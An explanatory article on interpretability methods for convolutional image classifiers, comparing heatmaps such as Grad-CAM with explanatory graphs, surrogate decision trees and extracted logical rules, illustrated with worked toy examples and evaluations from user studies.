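# Explaining convolutional neural networks to people with graphs and logical rules

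## What a convolutional network computes and what a heatmap leaves out

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that sorts images into classes such as "horse" or "train". Its criteria come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts a large number of numerical weights until the network correctly classifies most of a collection of labelled images. The finished network consists of those weights and the arithmetic that applies them to an image. Engineers used CNNs to recognise characters in the 1990s. Their current popularity dates from 2012, when a deep CNN beat the best earlier results in the ImageNet image classification challenge.

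A correct answer from such a network does not show what the answer was based on. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes a CNN trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. Masking the mouth, or pasting another mouth over it, barely changed the network's score. The network had learned to rely on other parts of the face that tend to go with lipstick, and its accuracy on test images would not have revealed this.

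The usual explanation is a heatmap (also called a saliency map), a picture that marks how much each region of the image mattered to the prediction. Fewer researchers explain these networks with graphs, decision trees and logical rules. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classifies graphs and trees as "structured representation" and notes that they are harder to produce than other explanations because someone has to define precisely what every node and edge stands for.

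### From pixels to a class score

The basic component of a CNN is the filter, or kernel, which is a small grid of weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. Then it slides the filter along and repeats the calculation at the next position. The results form a grid called the filter's feature map, which has high values where the filter's pattern appears in the image.

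Suppose a five-by-five-pixel image, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark, shows a bright block in the top right corner. Filter A responds to a vertical edge with dark on the left and bright on the right. Filter B responds to a horizontal edge with bright above and dark below.

```
Image          Filter A    Feature map A    Pooled A
0 0 1 1 1      -1  1       0 2 0 0          2 0
0 0 1 1 1      -1  1       0 2 0 0          1 0
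0 0 1 1 1                  0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0                  0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
               Filter B    Feature map B    Pooled B
                1  1       0 0 0 0          0 0
               -1 -1       0 0 0 0          1 2
                           0 1 2 2
                           0 0 0 0
```

Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, derive a formula for these sizes by counting the positions a filter can take. With an input of side *i*, a filter of side *k* and steps of length *s*, the output has side (*i* − *k*)/*s* + 1, rounded down to a whole number. Here that is (5 − 2)/1 + 1 = 4. The last column shows the result of pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping one number for each small window. Max pooling keeps the largest. A window of two by two cells, moving two cells at a time, turns a map of side 4 into one of side 2. Small shifts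 of the object in the picture then affect later layers less.

The final layer turns the maps into class scores. In one common design the network averages each map and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Both averages here are 0.75. Suppose there are two classes: "banner", which hangs from the top and ends in a lower edge, and "post", which runs down to the bottom of the picture. Let training have given "banner" the weights 1 for A and 2 for B, and "post" the weights 3 for A and −2 for B. The scores are then

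- banner: 1 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.25
- post: 3 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.75

A last step, softmax, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, here about 82% for "banner" and 18% for "post".

Real networks differ from this toy network mainly in scale. They stack many layers, often with hundreds of filters each, and a filter in a later layer works on all the feature maps from the layer before it. Early filters tend to detect edges and colours, while later ones tend to detect object parts. Between layers, the network typically sets negative responses to zero. Many networks also replace the simple average at the end with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

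The later filters are the natural ones to use in a verbal explanation, but they have no names, and some are hard to name. Zhang and Zhu point out that one filter may respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. Such a filter is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A concept here is a visual property that a person can recognise and name. Any explanation that labels the filter "head" will be wrong some of the time.

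To check a label, researchers often compare the region of an image where the filter responds strongly with the region that people have outlined as, say, "wheel". They use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. If the filter responds strongly in 12 cells and the outlined wheel fills 10, with 6 cells in both, the regions together cover 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 cells and the IoU is 6/16, or 0.375.

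### What a heatmap can and cannot show

The most popular way to make a heatmap is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). For a chosen class, it computes the gradient at every cell in the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. The gradient is how much the class score would change if the cell's value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image as a layer of colour. The heatmap is coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells for VGG, a widely used CNN.

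For the class "post", Grad-CAM gives filter A's pooled map in the toy network a weight of 0.75 and filter B's a weight of −0.5. The weighted sum of the two maps has 1.5 and 0 in the upper row and 0.25 and −1 in the lower row. These four values add up to 0.75, the score for "post". Grad-CAM then sets the −1 to zero, so the lower right cell, which held the strongest evidence against "post", looks the same on the heatmap as the upper right cell, where neither filter responded. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because they wanted only the regions that count in favour of a class, and their maps located objects less well without this step.

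Other methods do colour opposing evidence, but none of them can show negation, because they can't colour something that isn't in the picture. In an image of a real post, filter B responds nowhere and so leaves no mark on any map, even though the missing lower edge is what distinguishes a post from a banner.

A heatmap also doesn't show how pieces of evidence work together. If it highlights a car's headlight and wheel, the classification may have required both, or either one may have been enough, or each may have added a little to the score. The colours are the same in all three cases. Spatial relations are also lost. A heatmap of a teapot can mark the spout and the handle without indicating that they belong on opposite sides. And because a heatmap explains only one image, a person who wants to know what the network will do with the next one has to guess the rule from the coloured patches,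 then recognise the same features at another size and from another angle.

### A test with 64 people

By 2020, hardly anyone had tested with users of a CNN how much these gaps matter in practice. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran an online experiment with 64 participants, all of whom had a technical background. They took a version of VGG and trained it further on photographs of 20 kinds of object, but didn't maximize its performance because they wanted it to have weaknesses that people could discover.

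Each participant looked at 14 new photographs, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse", and predicted whether the network would detect the animal. With each photograph, the screen showed 12 similar training images and the network's results on them: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants saw heatmaps beside these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score back through the layers to the pixels. Half of those with heatmaps and half of those without also saw bar charts of the network's class scores. Nobody saw a heatmap of the new photograph itself, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples. They earned £8, plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

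Participants correctly predicted 60.7% of the outcomes with heatmaps and 55.1% without them. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. The bar charts had no significant effect, and neither aid changed how confident people felt. Both scores are below the 71% that a participant would have scored by answering "yes" every time, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly.

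Across all groups, people correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for these errors.) Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that people overestimate a network on difficult images, but add that their design, which included no images where the network correctly reported nothing, does not allow firm conclusions about each kind of outcome.

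The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people talked about. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, and the researchers sorted the answers into features that a heatmap could mark, such as legs or a tail, and general properties, such as colour, background or image quality. Features that a heatmap could mark made up 83.9% of the answers from people who had seen heatmaps and 54.6% of the answers from the others. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps helped people learn some of the features that mattered to the network. That is probably right, but the researchers counted what people named and did not check each answer against the network. They also raise the possibility that heatmaps draw attention away from properties like contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but have no particular location that a heatmap could highlight.

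That study tested one network, one heatmap method and two kinds of animal. Later research covers more ground, but its results are not much more favourable to heatmaps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, 47 of which included a comparison with no explanation at all. Of those 47, 55.3% found benefits, 70.2% found null effects and 29.8% found harm; the figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Heatmaps helped most reliably when people were looking for a bias or a bug. When the task was to predict the network's answer, no study found a consistent benefit. Müller's explanation is that heatmaps show people which parts of an image the network uses, but not what it does with the information there. In 25 of the studies, heatmaps were compared with an extended heatmap or another type of explanation, and they did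 worse in 76% of these. Müller warns against relying on the percentages, because they record only that an effect appeared somewhere in a study, not how strong it was. In one later comparison, graphs of image regions also did better than heatmaps.

### Graphs, rules and their match with the network

A graph here is a set of nodes joined by edges. In an explanation, the nodes may be object parts and the edges may mean "lies above" or "responds together with". In a directed graph, the edges are arrows. A directed acyclic graph is a directed graph in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. A family tree drawn from parents to children is one, and so is an ordinary CNN, whose results pass only from earlier layers to later ones. A decision tree is a directed acyclic graph with a single starting node and exactly one arrow into every other node. Each node holds a test, and the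 arrows leaving it represent the test's possible results.

Logical rules are built from statements that are either true or false. To get such statements from a CNN, researchers binarise its filters by choosing a threshold and counting a filter as active when its response exceeds it. A literal is a statement or its negation, such as "filter A is active" or "filter A is not active". A conjunction joins literals with "and" and is true only if all of them are true. A disjunction joins them with "or" and is true if at least one is. An if-then rule attaches a conclusion to such a combination. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) gives the pattern IF (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₅) THEN o₁, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Under this rule, the answer is class 1 if the first and fifth conditions hold and the second does not. Two rules with the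 same conclusion amount to a disjunction, because satisfying either one is enough to reach it.

This notation has room for the things that a heatmap leaves out. With a threshold of 0.2 on the averages, two rules describe the toy network:

- if A is active and B is active, then banner
- if A is active and B is not active, then post

The second rule includes the absence of the lower edge. Graphs do not automatically express this kind of negation, however. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) observed in *ERIC* that the nodes in earlier graph explanations of CNNs represented only things present in the image, and gave this as a reason to prefer logic.

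The two rules are also a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people see in its place. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes an early example, TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree from the outputs. The standard measure for a surrogate is fidelity, the share of inputs on which its output matches the network's. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful surrogate also reproduces the network's errors, such as classifying a husky as a wolf.

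Binarisation can lower the fidelity of the rules because it discards how strongly each filter responds. Suppose a second image shows a post that fills the three right-hand columns from top to bottom, with one dark pixel in the bottom right corner. Filter A now averages 1.0 and filter B 0.25. The network computes 3 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 for "post" and 1.5 for "banner", so it classifies the image as "post". The rules give "banner" because both filters exceed the threshold of 0.2, even though A's response is four times as strong as B's. A higher threshold would fix this image but might make the rules disagree with the network on others. The rules match the network on one of the two images so far, so their fidelity is 50%.

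Explanations of this kind are usually post-hoc, meaning that they are made for a network already trained, without redesigning it. The alternative is to build or train the network so that its parts have clear meanings from the start. Post-hoc methods work on networks already in use, but Wan and colleagues caution that post-hoc explanations may miss the mechanism that produced a prediction, because they are separate from the prediction itself. An explanation can also be local, covering one prediction as every heatmap does, or global, covering the model's behaviour over many inputs as the two rules are meant to.

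Rule extraction is older than the present interest in CNNs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues trace the first method to 1988, and the field already had its own classification by 1995, when Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Their best-known distinction concerns how far a method looks inside the network:

- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and learn rules that connect the two.
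- Decompositional methods write rules for individual units inside the network and then chain them together, so that the whole set accounts for the path from input to output.
- Eclectic methods inspect the internal units but produce rules that run directly from input to output.

For the toy network, a pedagogical method would collect pictures with the network's answers, "banner" or "post", and never examine filters A and B. Its rules could match the network's answer on every picture and still describe a different computation. A decompositional method is more likely to describe the mechanism, but its errors can build up from one layer to the next, and a deep network can produce an unmanageable number of rules. CNNs are harder to explain this way because most of the early methods expected inputs that already meant something, such as a patient's symptoms, and a rule about single pixels would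 be useless to a reader. The literals therefore have to come from filters, parts or regions, which may not correspond well to anything a person can name.

### How to test comprehension

High fidelity does not show that anyone understands the rules. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed three experiments with people that have since become standard. The simplest is a preference test, in which participants compare explanations and choose the better one. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a recent study of heatmap methods that includes Grad-CAM, asked its participants "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" In forward simulation, participants predict what the model will output for a given input, whether or not that output is correct. The experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues used forward simulation. In counterfactual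 simulation, participants see an input and the model's output and say what would have to change for the output to be different. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes a questionnaire of this kind about a CNN that classifies sequences of student actions. Participants choose from a list of additions and removals the edit that would alter the prediction. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) instead shows participants an altered input and asks them to predict the model's response.

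Preference is the easiest to measure but the weakest evidence, since people often like explanations that don't improve their performance. Müller cites work in which the higher-rated of two methods produced worse results. Simulation tests are harder to pass just by liking the explanation, but what they measure depends partly on whether it stays visible. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) let participants learn from heatmaps laid over time-series plots, then removed the heatmaps for the test, which checks what people have retained. If the explanation is a set of rules and stays visible, participants can score well by applying the rules mechanically, without having learned anything. For surrogate models, *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes predictions that match the AI from predictions that match the surrogate. These differ wherever the surrogate fails to reproduce the AI's output.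 For example, someone who had mastered both toy rules would call the chipped post a banner, which matches the rules but not the network's output.

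## Object parts arranged in graphs and decision trees

Unlike filters A and B in the toy network, filters in the later layers of a real network are often polysemantic. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. Building a graph whose nodes are object parts therefore requires either sorting such a filter's responses into separate parts after training or retraining the network so that each filter responds to only one part. Quanshi Zhang, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and his colleagues used the first approach for their explanatory graph and the second for their decision tree.

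### Splitting one filter into several parts

An explanatory graph has several layers, each corresponding to one convolutional layer of the network. Each node is a part pattern, which is a piece of the object that makes a particular filter respond. One filter can have dozens of part patterns. An edge connects two nodes in adjacent layers if their patterns tend to appear together with about the same displacement between them. Nodes in the upper layers usually represent large parts, and nodes in the lower layers usually represent smaller, simpler shapes within those parts.

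On any one image, a filter's feature map has several peaks, some on the animal and some on the background or a patch of texture. The method has to identify which peaks mark real parts. Zhang and colleagues assume that if a peak marks a real part, other filters will respond to neighbouring parts, and the distances between these responses will stay roughly constant from image to image. For example, a horse's ear is close to its face wherever the horse stands, but a fence post has no fixed position relative to either.

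They express this as a mixture model, a statistical model in which every observation comes from one of several sources and the task is to work out which. The observations are the filter's responses, weighted by strength, so that a response of 5 at some point counts as five observations there. Negative responses count as zero. The sources are the filter's *N* nodes plus a dummy node for noise, and each has the same prior probability, 1/(*N* + 1). The probability of an observation at position *p* is then

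P(*p*) = Σ 1/(*N* + 1) × P(*p* | *V*)

where the sum runs over all the nodes *V*, including the dummy. For a real node,

P(*p* | *V*) = γ × ∏ Normal(*p*; *p*ᵤ + μᵥ − μᵤ, σᵤ²)^(1/*M*)

The product runs over the *M* nodes *U* in the layer above that have an edge to *V*. The position of *U* in the present image is *p*ᵤ, and μᵥ − μᵤ is the usual displacement from *U* to *V*, so their sum is the expected position of *V* given *U*. The normal distribution is highest at that position and falls off around it. The exponent 1/*M* turns the product into a geometric average over the upper nodes, and γ is a scaling constant. For the dummy node, P(*p* | *V*) is γτ everywhere in the image.

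A simplified example with only horizontal positions, one upper node and γ left out shows how this separates a head from a neck. Suppose the upper node lies 100 pixels from the left edge of the picture. The head node usually lies 10 pixels to the left of it and the neck node 30 pixels to the right, so their expected positions are 90 and 130. Let σ be 10 pixels and the dummy's constant 0.001. The filter has peaks at 92, 127 and 200. For the peak at 92, the normal distribution gives 0.039 under the head node and 0.00003 under the neck node, so the head node accounts for 0.039/(0.039 + 0.00003 + 0.001), or 97%, of that peak. Likewise, the neck node accounts for 97% of the peak at 127. At 200 both values are practically zero, so the dummy accounts for nearly all of that peak. If the horse stood 50 pixels further to the right in another picture, the upper node would lie at 150 and both expected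 positions would move with it.

The method learns the graph from the top layer down, without anyone marking parts such as heads or necks in the images. Nodes in the top layer have nothing above them, so the method gives each one only a typical position in the picture. This works because the training pictures show the animal cropped from its surroundings. In the next layer down, the nodes start at random positions. The algorithm computes how much each node accounts for each response across all the training images, shifts the node's position to fit those responses better, and picks the 15 nodes in the layer above that make the observed feature maps most probable. It repeats these steps 20 times before moving to the layer below. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between assigning observations to sources and adjusting the sources.

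For a new image, the method places each node at the point on its filter's feature map where the response strength times P(*p* | *V*) is highest. This product is the node's score, and a high score means the part is probably there.

### Tests of the explanatory graph

*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, built graphs for VGG-16, two residual networks and the encoder of an image-generating network, using 37 animal categories from three collections of photographs. The graphs are very large. For VGG-16, the researchers used four of the 13 convolutional layers and gave each filter 20 or 40 nodes. Each of these four layers has 512 filters, so the graph has 61,440 nodes. Their drawing of one graph shows 1% of the nodes and 10% of those nodes' edges.

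One of the tests used human raters. For each node, they looked at the best-matching image patches, which together made up 30% of the node's total score, and counted how many showed the same part of the animal. They did the same for unprocessed filters. Zhang and colleagues report that the nodes corresponded to definite parts, while the filters mixed several. This is evidence that nodes can be named after parts, but the raters did not use the graph to predict or explain anything the network did.

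A second measure, location instability, needs no raters. It measures how much the distances from a node's position to three landmarks that people have marked on each bird (head, back and tail) vary between images, as a share of the image's diagonal. A node that consistently detects the same part should have a low value. The average for VGG-16 was 0.064 for the nodes and 0.140 for raw filters, compared with about 0.085 and 0.134 for the two residual networks, and 0.107 and 0.194 for the image-generating network. The comparison favors the nodes, since the method selects them for stable spatial relations and the filters were not trained for that. But the landmarks are an independent check, because the learning procedure never uses them.

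The third test was few-shot part localisation, or finding a part after seeing very few labelled examples. The researchers marked the head in three images per category and used a further graph to link the nodes near those heads to the word "head". This graph represents a head as any one of three templates, each combining many nodes that point to the expected centre of the head. The average normalised distance between the predicted and true positions was 0.086 on a large collection of bird photographs, 0.125 over 30 animal categories from ImageNet and 0.177 over six categories from a third collection. With the same three annotations, Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, achieved 0.413 at best on the birds. The closest competitor was an earlier method from the same group that did use part annotations to choose its patterns, with distances of 0.092, 0.134 and 0.177 on the same three collections.

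The results are more modest under a stricter criterion, which requires a predicted box to overlap the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5. The graph-based method succeeded on 39.1% of the ImageNet animals and 20.3% of the animals in the third collection, while the best competing method in the comparison scored 31.9% and 15.5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method is at a disadvantage here because it looks for the centre of a part and does not model its size.

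These are good results for a part detector, but the graph is incomplete as an explanation of a classifier because it ends at the last convolutional layer and contains no class scores. None of the tests could reveal this gap. The graph shows which parts the filters respond to and where, but not whether a horse's ear contributes more to the "horse" score than its hoof does, or contributes at all. Some later concept graphs supply this link with a second, separately trained network. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an advantage over Grad-CAM that heatmaps made from their nodes cover all the parts of the animal evenly instead of concentrating on the ones that best distinguish the class. This is a drawback for someone who wants to know why the network gave a certain answer.

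The treatment of noise raises a similar problem. To show what the graph retains, the researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth of the nodes, deleted all other responses and reconstructed the picture from what remained. The reconstruction kept the animal but lost the background and minor details. But a network may well use the background. If it recognised cows partly by the grass they stand on, the graph would still contain only cow parts, because the grass has no stable position relative to the cow and its peaks would go to the dummy node. Zhang and colleagues call the graph a rough representation and say that textures remain difficult to separate out.

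Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi objected that earlier graphs hold only positive evidence. The objection also applies here, since a node can only stand for something that is in the picture. Logic programs with negated filters can represent an absence directly.

### Retraining filters to stand for parts

The decision tree connects parts with the class score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. They first add a penalty, which they call the filter loss, to the training procedure so that each filter in the top convolutional layer responds to one part.

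If a feature map has *L* by *L* cells, a part can be in any one of *L*² places or be absent, which makes *L*² + 1 possibilities. The loss is the negative of the mutual information between the filter's feature maps and these possibilities:

Loss = −Σ P(μ) Σ P(*x* | μ) log [P(*x* | μ)/P(*x*)]

where μ is a possible location, *x* is a feature map, and the sums run over all of both. Mutual information is high when knowing the location tells one a lot about the map. To keep the loss low, a filter must therefore have a single peak when its part is visible and stay silent when it is not. A filter that responds to a head and a neck in the same picture has two peaks and incurs a penalty, so training pushes it towards one of them. The penalty also works against filters for textures, which tend to repeat across a picture. As with the explanatory graph, no one labels any parts during training.

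However, the tree explains a network made for this purpose. The researchers replaced the top convolutional layer, added another above it and trained both together with the fully connected layers, using a separate network for each animal category. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, call this retraining the method's obvious shortcoming. The method also excludes residual networks, a very common type of CNN, because the filter loss does not work with the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer.

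Once the filters stand for parts, the next step is to find out how much each contributes to the score. The fully connected layers look complicated, but for any single image they amount to a weighted sum, because the only nonlinear thing they do is set negative values to zero, and for a given image it is clear which values those are. The weights are the gradients of the class score, the same quantities that Grad-CAM averages. As each filter has only one peak, Zhang and colleagues reduce its whole feature map to one number and get

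*y* ≈ *g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

where *y* is the class score, *x*₁ is the strength of the first filter's response and *g*₁ is its weight for this image. Another image has other weights. For a standing bird the network may rely on filters for the head, for example, and for a flying bird on filters for the wings.

The tree groups images with similar weights. At the start, each training image of the category is a separate leaf attached directly to the root. The algorithm then repeatedly merges two of the root's branches under a new node. The new node's weights point in the direction with the highest total cosine similarity to the weights of all the images below it, and a penalty on the number of filters removes those that matter little. The algorithm chooses which branches to merge using an objective that rewards the tree for distinguishing the category from other images and penalises it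 for having many branches at the top. Merging stops when it no longer improves the objective. The finished tree runs from a few coarse "decision modes" near the root to individual images at the leaves.

### One prediction followed through the tree

Suppose a bird network has three filters in its top layer, which someone has examined and labelled "head", "wing" and "feet". For a picture of a standing bird, the filters respond with strengths of 2, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and *b* is zero. The class score is 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

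The root of the tree has two branches. One comes from pictures of standing birds and has the weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The other comes from flying birds and has the weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0. To choose between them, the method compares each set of weights with the picture's own. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products:

- standing: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
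- flying: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.48

The picture follows the standing branch. At this level, the estimated contributions are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from the head and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from the feet, or 60% and 40% of an estimated score of 2.0. Further down, the nodes cover fewer pictures and fit them more closely. If this picture was a training image, the path can end at its own leaf, which has the picture's exact weights. There the head contributes 1.6 and the feet 0.6, or 73% and 27% of the true score.

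Choosing a branch in this tree requires the picture's gradients, which only the network can supply, so someone with a printed copy of the tree and a new photograph could not get past the first node. A person can follow an ordinary decision tree by looking at the picture and answering a question at each node.

Weights in the tree can be negative, so the presence of a part can count as evidence against a class. The absence of a part can't count as evidence either way, because a part that isn't in the picture has a response of zero and contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

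The part names are also less reliable than they look. For the 30 ImageNet animals, people examined the filters and labelled them by hand. For the other two collections, the researchers gave each filter the name of the landmark nearest to the region where it usually responds. This method names every filter, including any that the filter loss has failed to tie to a single part.

### Coarse nodes, fine nodes and fidelity

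Zhang and colleagues measured how well the tree matches the network at different depths. The VGG-16 network itself had an average accuracy of 96.7% over the 30 ImageNet animals.

| Layer of the tree | Average number of nodes | Fitness of contributions | Accuracy | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% | 0.052 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 0.30 | 89.0% | 0.064 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% | 0.063 |
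| 50th | 236.5 | 0.52 | 88.6% | 0.049 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% | 0.034 |
| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 87.8% | 0.00 |

"Fitness" compares the contributions of the filters in the tree's explanation with their contributions in the network. It works like IoU, with contributions in place of areas. In the bird example, the standing node has a fitness of (1.2 + 0.6)/(1.6 + 0.8) = 0.75. The leaves score 1.00 by definition, because they are copies of the network's weights.

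Only the second layer, with about five nodes, is small enough for a person to take in at a glance. Its fitness is 0.23, so this short explanation gives a poor account of which filters contributed to the prediction. The other networks scored between 0.33 and 0.47 at this layer, but they too needed far more nodes to get a close match. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), a survey of people who read such trees, found that the most important influence on comprehension was how deep in the tree a reader had to go to answer a question, so explanations at the fiftieth layer would probably be hard to understand.

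The tree estimates the contributions of parts more accurately than those of single filters. To find the true contribution of a part such as the breast, the researchers deleted the responses of all its filters and measured how much the score fell. For the bird photographs, the average difference between the true contribution and the tree's estimate was 0.013 of the mean score at the second layer and 0.009 at the hundredth. Errors on individual filters can cancel out when the filters of one part are added together, which may explain why these differences are small despite the low fitness. The formula in the paper also averages differences that may be positive or negative, so overestimates in some images can offset underestimates in others.

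Accuracy is highest near the root and falls as fitness rises. Zhang and colleagues explain that the tree summarises what images of the category have in common and largely ignores other images, so the finer nodes don't help to tell the two apart. In two cases the second layer was more accurate than the network. With a smaller network called VGG-M, for example, it classified 97.2% of the bird test correctly, compared with 96.0% for the network. This doesn't make the tree a better surrogate, because it means that the tree and the network classified some of the images differently.

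The paper does not report how often the tree and the network agree, but their accuracies limit the possible range. For the ImageNet animals, VGG-16 is wrong on 3.3% of the pictures and the second layer of the tree on 5.6%. Since there are only two possible answers, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which must happen on between 2.3% and 8.9% of the pictures. The fidelity, or rate of agreement, is therefore between 91.1% and 97.7%. That is high, though these networks only had to decide whether a picture showed one kind of animal.

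The only human participants were the people who labelled filters. The study's evidence that the tree is useful consists of example images and the numbers above.

### CNN2DT and trees from ordinary filters

The same idea can work without retraining if the names come from another source. *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Jia, Lin and colleagues, describes CNN2DT, an interactive system from 2020. CNN2DT leaves the convolutional part of the network unchanged, treats its outputs as features, and learns a decision tree that imitates only the classifier behind it. This avoids an enormous tree of tests on single pixels.

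Each feature is named after the label whose regions it overlaps most, measured by intersection over union (IoU) on a separate collection of labelled images. A test such as "feature A < 1.2" then becomes "eye < 1.2". The tree is an ordinary decision tree with a threshold at each node. Unlike the tree from Zhang and colleagues, it can express absence, because a low value of "eye" roughly means that there is no eye.

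Its fidelity is lower, however. In the main example, a VGG-16 network sorts small photographs into ten classes with an accuracy of 89.5%. The tree matches the network on 75% of them, so for the other quarter, a reader gets an explanation of an answer that the network did not give. The names can also be poor, because the label with the highest IoU is chosen even when the overlap is small, and the collection of outlined images limits which labels are possible. Jia and colleagues list among the limitations the dependence on labelled data and features that have several meanings, or none that a person can interpret.

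CNN2DT shows the tree alongside other displays, such as a view of how the images flow through the tree and a ranking of example images for each feature. Jia and colleagues report that their user study showed the system to be effective. The result applies to the tree and the displays together, so it doesn't establish how much people would understand from the tree alone.

In *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pears and Sharma (2025) kept the tree small in a different way, by retraining the last layers of a VGG-16 network until only two or three of its 512 feature maps had nonzero values. They enlarged each of these maps to the size of the image, kept the brightest 5% of its pixels and drew a box around each remaining patch. The tree's features are the area, perimeter and aspect ratio of each box, and the quarter of the image it is in.

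On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the resulting decision tree distinguished men from women with 89.6% accuracy. One of its paths leads to "male" if the box around the lip and left cheek has a perimeter of more than about 105 pixels and the box at the left eyebrow is tiny. On photographs of cats and dogs, the tree used three features, all from a single feature map, and was 87.6% accurate. It first tests whether the aspect ratio of the "face" exceeds 0.644.

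These rules are easy to misread because the "face" is a box around the pixels where one filter responds most strongly, so its area is not the area of the animal's face. The method keeps a fixed share of the pixels, so the features record the place and shape of the response but not its strength. Pears and Sharma assigned names such as "lip and left cheek" by looking at sample images, and they say this was much harder for the cats and dogs, which appear at all angles and distances.

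The printed rules also contradict each other if read literally. The first rule for the animals gives "dog" for a high aspect ratio and "cat" for everything else. The second gives "cat" if the ratio is low and the area small, and "dog" otherwise. An animal with a low ratio and a large area is therefore a cat by the first rule and a dog by the second. The tree has no such conflict, because each picture follows only one path. But the paper offers users the rules, and Pears and Sharma did not test them with people. A trial with a few readers would probably have exposed the problem.

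They describe the CelebA tree as essentially faithful to the network, but they measured accuracy against the true labels. For the cats and dogs, the network was right on 93.1% of the pictures and the tree on 87.6%. If both figures refer to the same pictures, the tree could agree with the network on anywhere from 80.7% to 94.5% of them.

### Unstable trees

Mutahar and Miller also object that the structure of CNN2DT's trees was unstable when the number of training examples varied. This happens because, at each node, the algorithm picks the single test that best separates the examples it has. If "eye" and "muzzle" separate cats from dogs almost equally well, a few extra photographs can decide which one goes at the top. All the later tests then apply to different groups of images, so they may change too.

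Two trees built this way can have nearly the same fidelity yet give different reasons for the same answer from the same network. This matters most to readers who take the order of the tests for the order of the network's reasoning, and less to those who only want to predict the output, since either tree will do. Zhang and colleagues also build their trees with a greedy procedure, in which an early merger affects all the later ones, and Pears and Sharma use a standard tree learner. Neither paper reports whether the tree stays the same when the training images change.

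### Telling bird species apart with a tree

Mutahar and Miller tested their decision-tree system, TreeICE, with people. It takes its features from an ordinary trained network and needs no labelled parts. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the network's feature maps as sums of a few recurring patterns, or concepts, with no negative amounts allowed. The system scores each concept by averaging its strength over the image, and a decision tree learns to predict the network's answer from these scores. Instead of a concept's name, each node shows five photographs with the relevant region highlighted, such as a warbler's yellow body, and the branches are labelled "similar" and "not similar".

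ICE, an existing method used for comparison, extracts the same kind of concepts but combines them in a weighted sum. It shows users a separate list of concepts and weights for each class. Averaged over many settings, the weighted sums matched the network on 88.9% of images, and the trees matched it on 78.7%.

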